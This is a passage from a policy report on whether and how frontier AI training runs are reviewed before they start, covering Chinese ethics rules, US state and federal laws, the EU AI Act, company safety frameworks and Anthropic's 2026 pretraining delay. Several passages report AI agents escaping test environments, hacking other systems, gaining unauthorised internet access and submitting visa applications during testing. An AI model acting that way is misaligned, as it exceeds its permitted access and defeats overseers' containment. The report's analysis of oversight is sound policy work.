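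Article 26 of the AI measures lets an organisation skip the second review if the activity is already subject to registration, filing or official approval and that process includes ethical requirements. The 2023 measures had a similar exception, but gave only official approval as an example. The industry ministry said in its explanation of the new rules (2026) that the exception effectively reduces companies' compliance burden.

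The exception could remove much of the outside review of large language models. A chatbot like the Shanghai company's matches the item on public opinion, but it must also register before release. If registration qualifies it for the exception, no outside panel has to examine the project before training, and the authorities first look at a finished model. The company's own committee would still have to review the plan. A model that the company never offered to the public might not have to register, so on a literal reading it could need the second review that a public chatbot avoids.

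Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm. The articles it translates do not contain that requirement, though another rule or an official form might.

### Evidence from companies and cities

Some companies had ethics committees before the law required them. The law firm Han Kun (2023) wrote in April of that year that many AI companies had already begun to set them up voluntarily. SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software and large AI models, established its committee in January 2020, according to its *AI Ethics and Governance*. An undated company release lists six members, two of them outside advisers. That is one fewer than the 2023 minimum, though SenseTime may have expanded the committee since. In the company's sustainability report for 2025, *2025 年可持續發展報告*, the chairman writes that it is promoting ethics review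 throughout the life of its products. The social networking app Soul announced a committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026).

These announcements are evidence that the committees exist, but not that any has changed or stopped a project. As of early December 2026, research for this report had found no published decision by a Chinese committee on training a large model, and no penalty against an AI developer under the 2023 or 2026 measures. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report on them by March 31 each year. The measures require reviewers to publish their procedures but not their decisions, so refusals could be common without outsiders knowing.

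Local governments are still building much of the system. Chongqing's guidelines (2024) go further than the national text and list the management, development, supply and use of AI as activities that need review. In May 2026 the government announced a pilot programme to refine provincial rules, help organisations set up committees and explore service centres (gov.cn). That August the industry ministry said it was organising AI ethics review in several cities (Beijing News, 2026).

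Chinese scholars disagree about how promising the rules are. In *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review* (2024), Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin praise the list of risky activities and the second review. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, is much more critical in the law journal *当代法学* (2025). Zhao finds that review is often a formality and blames vague rules about what needs review, which standards apply and what procedure to follow. Zhao would require review committees only for sensitive research, and would have regulators consider the committees' findings alongside security assessments. Zhao's article appeared before the AI measures, which made the criteria more detailed but left "sensitive" undefined.

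More recent comments suggest that the problems remain. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026) that medical ethics committees vary widely in competence. Those committees have had far more practice than the ones that review AI. The economist Jiang Xiaojuan said in November 2026, at the founding of China's first national society for science and technology ethics, that ethical principles were hard to put into effect because they lacked concrete measures (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

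### A working example or a paper duty

On a favourable reading, China already has the kind of review that many advocates of prospective review want for AI. The rules bind private companies and apply before research begins, whether or not it involves human subjects. A committee can stop a project that is under way, and an outside panel can block listed work before it starts. Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuing oversight of drugs and medical research. The deadlines also weaken the objection that review must take too long. The two stages should take about 60 days in total, which is short for a project that may need months of computation, although complicated cases can take longer.

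Sceptics can answer that the company appoints the first committee, that the most important terms are undefined, and that registration may replace the only outside review. They can also point to the rules' political purpose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the industry ministry's draft, writes that committees are meant to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Party group (2022) presents research ethics as part of strengthening the Party's leadership over science. The government's list includes public opinion but not weapons, which suggests that catastrophic accidents are not its main worry.

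Although the rules have a political aim, they also address real harms. Committees have to look for discrimination, poor privacy protection and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that pushes delivery drivers too hard, all problems that critics of AI in other countries also raise. The political aim could even make officials enforce the rules more seriously, but they would probably focus on a model's output about the government rather than on whether it helps someone make a pathogen.

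The text of the rules supports the favourable reading, but the little that is known about practice fits the sceptical one better. The AI measures are only eight months old, however, and the lack of published decisions is weak evidence because American review boards seldom publish theirs either. Outsiders have tested the American boards, as GAO did with its fictitious surgical study, but no similar public test of the Chinese committees has been found. The science ministry should already have useful evidence in the annual reports. It could publish how many AI projects the committees had changed or refused, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

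## What laws and companies require before a frontier training run

China's rules can require a committee to approve AI research before it starts, but no such requirement has been found in the main frontier AI laws of the United States and the European Union. Under those laws, developers publish safety plans, estimate how much computing they use, and report problems. The closest requirement is a form that some companies would have to file before developing a model, but nobody has to approve it.

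### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer of such a model with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, protects the model's weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

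The decision to start training is not on that list. An established developer will already have a framework when its next run begins, but it does not have to assess the model it plans to train. The first public document the law requires about a particular model is a transparency report, due by the time of release. Large developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials might learn of a dangerous model before the public does, but only after the company has trained it.

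*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims. Rules written too early might lock in bad methods, and the evidence gathered now should help lawmakers write better rules. NIH's trouble revising its first recombinant DNA guidelines supports the concern about early rules. The drawback is that a mistake in a training plan would be discovered only after the company had acted on it.

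California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. No official would have had to approve the protocol. The shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial parts. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it.

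New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53. As amended, it also appears to require large developers to file an ownership statement with a new state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement would not include information about the model.

Legislators in New York and California considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition in New York, and that California legislators added it to their bill in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers in California need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since approved SB 315, a law that requires outside evaluation. A rule that let outsiders refuse permission to train a model would probably meet even more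 resistance than these proposals to have outsiders examine finished ones.

### Notification and risk assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know before training starts whether a model will cross it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells them to estimate the computation before the large pretraining run begins.

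The hypothetical model with 400 billion weights falls just short of the American threshold but is almost ten times over the European one. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but could start training the same day without waiting for a reply.

The Act also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

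A company that signs the Code must have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development, it runs quick tests on the unfinished model at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. It then does a full risk assessment before releasing the model. The company also promises to continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable.

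This promise covers the training run itself, which SB 53 does not. Under it, a company could stop a run partway through because of a test on a checkpoint. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them, so this is not prospective review.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of losing the European market might make a company more careful during training, but it would matter much less to a company that planned to use the model only internally.

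### The 2023 reporting order and the FRONTIER Act

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report their security measures and the results of safety tests. The department could not refuse a run. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

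The White House has since taken more interest in finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered a mandatory government review before release, but in its June order it only invited companies to give the government early access. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, and that only participating companies would know the details. Neither the order nor the framework requires anything before training.

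Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a broader federal law on July 23, 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would sort their developers into three tiers, each of which would also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

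| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a framework; have a yearly outside audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
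| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The registration rule is weaker than a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill contains no procedure for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, a trivial sum compared with the cost of a frontier run.

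New developers would have even less to do before starting a run. A company's registration would be due 90 days after it first qualified as a large frontier developer, which could happen when it started its first frontier run. With 50,000 chips, twice as many as in the earlier example, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days and finish the run before the registration was due.

The licensed organisations would work more like an ethics committee. They would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The main difficulty for the Pennsylvania boards in the Gelsinger case was that they relied on what the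 researchers chose to report. Assessors would avoid this because they would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

Assessors would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new abilities undermined an earlier finding. Many training runs take less than six months, so a run could begin and end between two regular reports. The developer would choose and pay its assessor, as drug companies choose and pay commercial review boards. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry.

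An assessor could not stop a run itself, but would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

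This is the strongest power over training in any of these American measures, but it is designed for emergencies. Before a run begins, there is no model to test, and a forecast would rarely be enough to prove that a catastrophe was impending. The Secretary could make a much better case partway through the run if tests on a checkpoint revealed something alarming. Even then, the developer might argue that a model does not become a "frontier model" until its training passes 10^26 operations.

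The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for catastrophic risk reports, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. None of those laws requires approval for training, so the bill would remove few of the duties developers have before a run, and the emergency power might add a new constraint.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. Subramanyam also wanted new rules on containing models during testing, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had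 reached the House floor. No report of a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act had turned up by early December.

### What the companies have promised

SB 53 gives a company's own framework legal force. If a large developer writes that it will stop training under certain conditions and then continues anyway, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But a company that expected to break a promise could first remove it from the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

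Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made the clearest promise of this kind, which was to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and says it would delay development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but a developer can almost always make it, because some rival might not stop.

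The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI would halt further work until it had specified them. An internal advisory group examines the evidence, but the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

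Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses regular tests to warn when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Once a model reaches that level, the company reviews a safety case before release and, for some abilities, before large-scale use by its own staff. The company does not promise a similar review before training starts.

These policies rely on tests of existing models, which makes sense because tests are better evidence than forecasts. The policies are therefore more useful for stopping or slowing a run than for deciding whether to begin one. At all three companies, the people who make these decisions work for the organisation that would bear the cost of stopping.

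### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

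The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

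A company that missed these dates would face no penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that audits also have no completion date, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which companies must watch their models' behaviour. None of the published commitments mentions the decision to begin a training run. An auditor could still ask how a company makes that decision, and a board committee could insist on making it. But directors answer to the company's owners, so a committee's review would be internal, like the review Facebook set up after its emotional contagion study.

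The task force has also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Officials can learn from incident reports which kinds of test go wrong. A reviewer who had seen the plan for the Anthropic test might have asked whether the model could reach real government websites.

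### Capable models below the threshold

All of these American laws and bills use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models they cover. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than this, so the threshold already misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Registering the developer would not solve the problem, because the FRONTIER Act requires a company's framework to cover only its frontier models. A very large developer could train a highly capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations and not have to report on it.

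The bill would make this hard to correct. The official in charge would have to review the threshold at least every two years and account for better algorithms, but could only raise it. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, lowering the threshold would take a new act of Congress. In California, the Department of Technology is to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and these could include a lower threshold.

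The European threshold of 10^25 operations would catch many of the models that the American one misses. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of what it can do or how widely people use it. That power is useful before or after release, but not before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A rule that applies before training has to rely on something already known, such as computation, spending or the developer's record. The FRONTIER Act already measures spending and could have used it to cover every large run by the richest developers.

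A lower threshold covers more harmless models. But 25,000 of the chips described earlier would still need almost 12 days to reach 10^25 operations, which is far beyond most university laboratories. Covering some harmless runs would do little damage if developers only had to send a notice, as in Europe, but much more if each run had to wait for approval.

### The European research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research. These exemptions spare scientists from following product rules for every experiment, but they are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess risks that arise from a model's development.

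One way to reconcile the two is to say that a company must have dealt with the risks of developing a model only if it sells that model in Europe. The Commission's guidelines fit this reading fairly well, because they treat a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run. But the duty would not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research, even though such a model could do harm from inside the company.

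The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

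The lawyers' argument is plausible if the agents ran on unreleased models, but weaker if the models were already on sale, because the exemption covers only the time before sale. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting outside the laboratory, but nobody intended the escape. On that reading, the law applies to a careful field trial but not to a laboratory test from which an agent escapes.

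The EU's main law on selling medicines exempts products intended for research trials, but a separate regulation requires an ethics committee to review a clinical trial before it begins. The AI Act also leaves research to other laws, such as those on data protection and computer crime, but none of them requires anyone to review a training run before it starts.

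## Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026

A developer can also delay a training run voluntarily. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. No frontier AI law required the delay.

### The terms of the delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the essay's paragraph on the delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) for its next generation of models than the company had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei adds that the company acted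 "proactively", not in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

Amodei attributes the decision to "we" without naming a person or committee. The paragraph also leaves out what the higher standard is, how far short of it the company fell and which tests, if any, showed this. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. On these terms, an outsider could not tell in January whether the company had met its standard or lowered it.

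Anthropic had already promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei does not invoke that promise in the paragraph, so this delay looks like a separate decision.

The work planned for the delay makes sense before pretraining. A thief can copy a checkpoint as soon as one exists, so security has to be ready when the run begins. Bad data is also much easier to remove before training. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) lists the main tasks as fixing vulnerabilities, setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, and cleaning both its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports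 that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

### Staff moves and continuing research

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) teams. Constantin adds that they include several of the most senior people in capabilities work. Dozens of others had moved indefinitely in recent months. If the new group also stays indefinitely, the transfers could slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does.

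Anthropic also set two limits on models that already exist. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), which delayed some launches. It restricted the internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

Smaller research projects continued. Rojas reports that Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Engineers use small test runs to choose a model's design, so the run that starts in January may be better planned than the one that would have started in November. The delay therefore gives safety staff more time, but it does not keep the next model's abilities at the level they would have reached without it.

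### Fourteen days before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei thinks models can't yet do this without human help and understanding but may be able to soon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

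If each model had to help build the next one, a 14-day wait would limit a company to about 26 generations a year, however fast training became. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation, which would allow only four to six. Developers currently produce far fewer than 26 generations a year, so the 14-day limit would hardly constrain them today. Its more immediate use is to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

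The rule leaves Anthropic considerable discretion. The company decides which models advance the frontier, and staff can still use older models for capabilities research during the wait. The 14-day wait starts when training ends, but that date is not obvious for a model that goes through several rounds of post-training. A developer wanting to avoid the wait could use an unfinished checkpoint for research, unless the rule also covered checkpoints.

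The delay came weeks after Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

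### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had committed Anthropic in September to admitting outside evaluators. They would have the same kind of access as employees, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

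Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which means evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

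Unlike the Pennsylvania boards in the Gelsinger case, METR can examine internal evidence itself. It also publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove confidential information first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was withheld but have to trust METR's account of it.

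*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. These ties do not prove that METR's findings are biased, but they would matter more if METR had the power to approve training runs, because the people approving a run could have friends at the company.

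### The five questions

**What triggers review?** Anthropic delayed the run because it regarded the planned model as part of a new generation. A company knows its own plans, so it can make this judgment without a compute threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted that this run would qualify. The smaller experiments went ahead.

Amodei writes mainly about dangers to the public, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but better security for the model weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A measure that made the public safer but the product worse would be a harder test of whether the company puts the public's interests first.

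Anthropic presumably based its decision on internal assessments. An outside reviewer has an essay that describes the result, but no safety case to examine.

Anthropic set the standard, judged itself against it and will decide when it has done enough. Its finding that it had not met the standard counts in its favour, because the run would probably have started on time if the check had been a formality.

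As its own reviewer, Anthropic can stop anything it does, including a run already under way and its own staff's use of a model. It can also reverse a decision to stop something whenever it chooses, and it has a financial reason to do so.

Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic wrote a testable condition for starting pretraining into its frontier AI framework, California could enforce that condition until the company changed the framework.

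### What outsiders can verify

It is much harder for outsiders to see that a training run did not start than to see whether Anthropic has released a new model. Amodei announced the delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining was due to begin, without naming the model or giving the run's original start date. Even someone who measured the electricity used by Anthropic's data centres would have trouble telling pretraining from reinforcement learning or from serving customers.

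Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models, in which case it could be using the chips for post-training as usual. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thinks someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Anthropic also sold shares to the public on November 19, and investors could sue over a false statement that affected the price. The risk of whistleblowing and lawsuits makes an outright lie unlikely, but it does little to address Archimedes's concern, because a company can truthfully announce that it has delayed a run it was in no hurry to start.

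METR's staff could probably tell whether the delay was real from the schedule before the decision and the jobs now running on Anthropic's chips. No statement from METR confirming the delay had turned up by early December.

### Whether six weeks matters

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, calls the combination of the delay and the staff transfers costly. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

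In his September argument for slowing down, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough for researchers to learn how alignment fails by studying them. The six-week delay is about 12% of one year. It may be enough to fix known security holes or filter a data set, but it is very little time to solve an open research problem, and Amodei does not claim the delay will solve one.

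Amodei rejects a complete stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. RogerDearnaley illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60% if a rival does, quitting would make things worse. On the same assumptions, a short delay that created a 10% chance of a rival taking the lead would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome with Anthropic leading from 80% to a little over 82%, since 0.9 × 82.2% + 0.1 × 60% is about 80%.

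All these figures are guesses. The reasoning also depends on Anthropic being right that it is the more careful developer. A rival that believed the same about itself could use the same calculation to justify going faster.

### The response from other developers

Anthropic hopes its example will spread. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates choose the company for a responsible practice, tell its competitors why, and so push them to adopt it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the push towards safety makes up for the push towards superintelligence.

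On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. It reports no new delay at OpenAI. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models, Constantin notes. Unlike the signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, Anthropic did not get its competitors to stop with it.

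*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Lotz describes a delay in September, possibly part of the same slowdown, after an internal model got unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic also announced a training pause around that time. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the two companies' pauses but added, "Next time let’s do it proactively". According to Amodei, Anthropic paused proactively in November.

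### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) argues that Amodei should not be the one to do so. It responds to the first essay and appeared more than two months before the delay became public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei did not postpone the company's stock market listing despite this concern. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

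The November delay is some evidence against this, since Anthropic accepted a setback that nobody had imposed on it. But Karpf's more general point would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere. A chief executive has duties to shareholders and may be replaced by someone less cautious, and the public has no say in the standard or who applies it.

Karpf also rejects the comparison with banks, whose supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there and can fine the bank. He predicts that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Anthropic's ban on owning its shares does not address that temptation. Requiring evaluators to wait a few years before joining a company they had assessed would help, though it might also make them harder to recruit.

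Amodei's November essay warns against trusting the industry to regulate itself and asks Congress for a law that would let government agencies block a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). This contradicts Karpf's claim that Amodei believes the industry can be trusted to regulate itself.

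## Proposals for outside approval of training runs

Before Amodei asked Congress for a power to block training runs, researchers had designed several ways for outsiders to review them. The designs differ mainly in what triggers a review and whether the reviewer can refuse approval.

### From notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing approval gradually. At first, a company planning a training run above 10^26 operations would only have to tell the government. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, covering the model's expected abilities and dangers, the company's security and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment. Eventually, a regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological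 experiments, and could refuse if it was not satisfied that the risks were low enough.

Belfield proposes enforcing these rules through the supply of chips. Governments could prevent a company that refused oversight from acquiring enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors of large data centres could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run, though the auditor would not learn what it was computing.

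The gradual approach would give officials practice with risk assessments before they had to refuse anyone. Its weak point is the threshold, which Belfield expected to rise over time. He admitted that the plan would become much less attractive if better algorithms could substitute for more computation. Kaplan's disclosure that some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that this substitution is already happening.

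### The comparison with drug approval

Several people have called for an "FDA for AI". Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation, asks what that would involve in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and later developed the analysis with Carson Ezell. Carpenter considers the essential feature of the FDA's system to be its combination of compulsory experiments and a veto over sales. Companies have a strong reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next drug too.

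Carpenter finds that AI fits this system badly. Every patient in a trial takes the same drug, so the regulator can combine thousands of results, but developers and their customers can cheaply modify a model, and it is unclear which modified versions count as new products. Reviewers will have too many models to examine and will miss dangers if the definition is too broad, and some dangerous models will escape review if it is too narrow.

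The harms are also less familiar. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its frequency. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI's harms. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models describe harms that have never happened, much as officers do in a war game. Carpenter also warns against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

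Finally, a drug is hard to develop and sell in secret, while a developer might be able to hide a model. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal a shelved model and use it.

Drug regulation also applies at a different stage than Belfield proposes. A company can make a new molecule without asking the FDA, but it needs clearance before giving the drug to people. The closest equivalent in AI is when a trained model first works with staff or outside systems. The comparison therefore supports a check before internal deployment more strongly than one before pretraining, although the risk of theft is a reason to start earlier.

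Carpenter does not rule out approval, and suggests that governments could begin with registration and learn from the results. Carpenter also cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A regulator that wanted better security for a training run should therefore probably insist on seeing the improvements before the run began, rather than accept a promise to make them later.

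### Dual-use categories for language models

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) adapts to generative AI the seven effects listed in biology's policies on dual use research of concern (DURC). For example, "disrupting immunity" becomes outpacing defenses such as watermarks and fact-checking tools. Changing which species a germ infects becomes making misuse easier, so that more people can attempt it.

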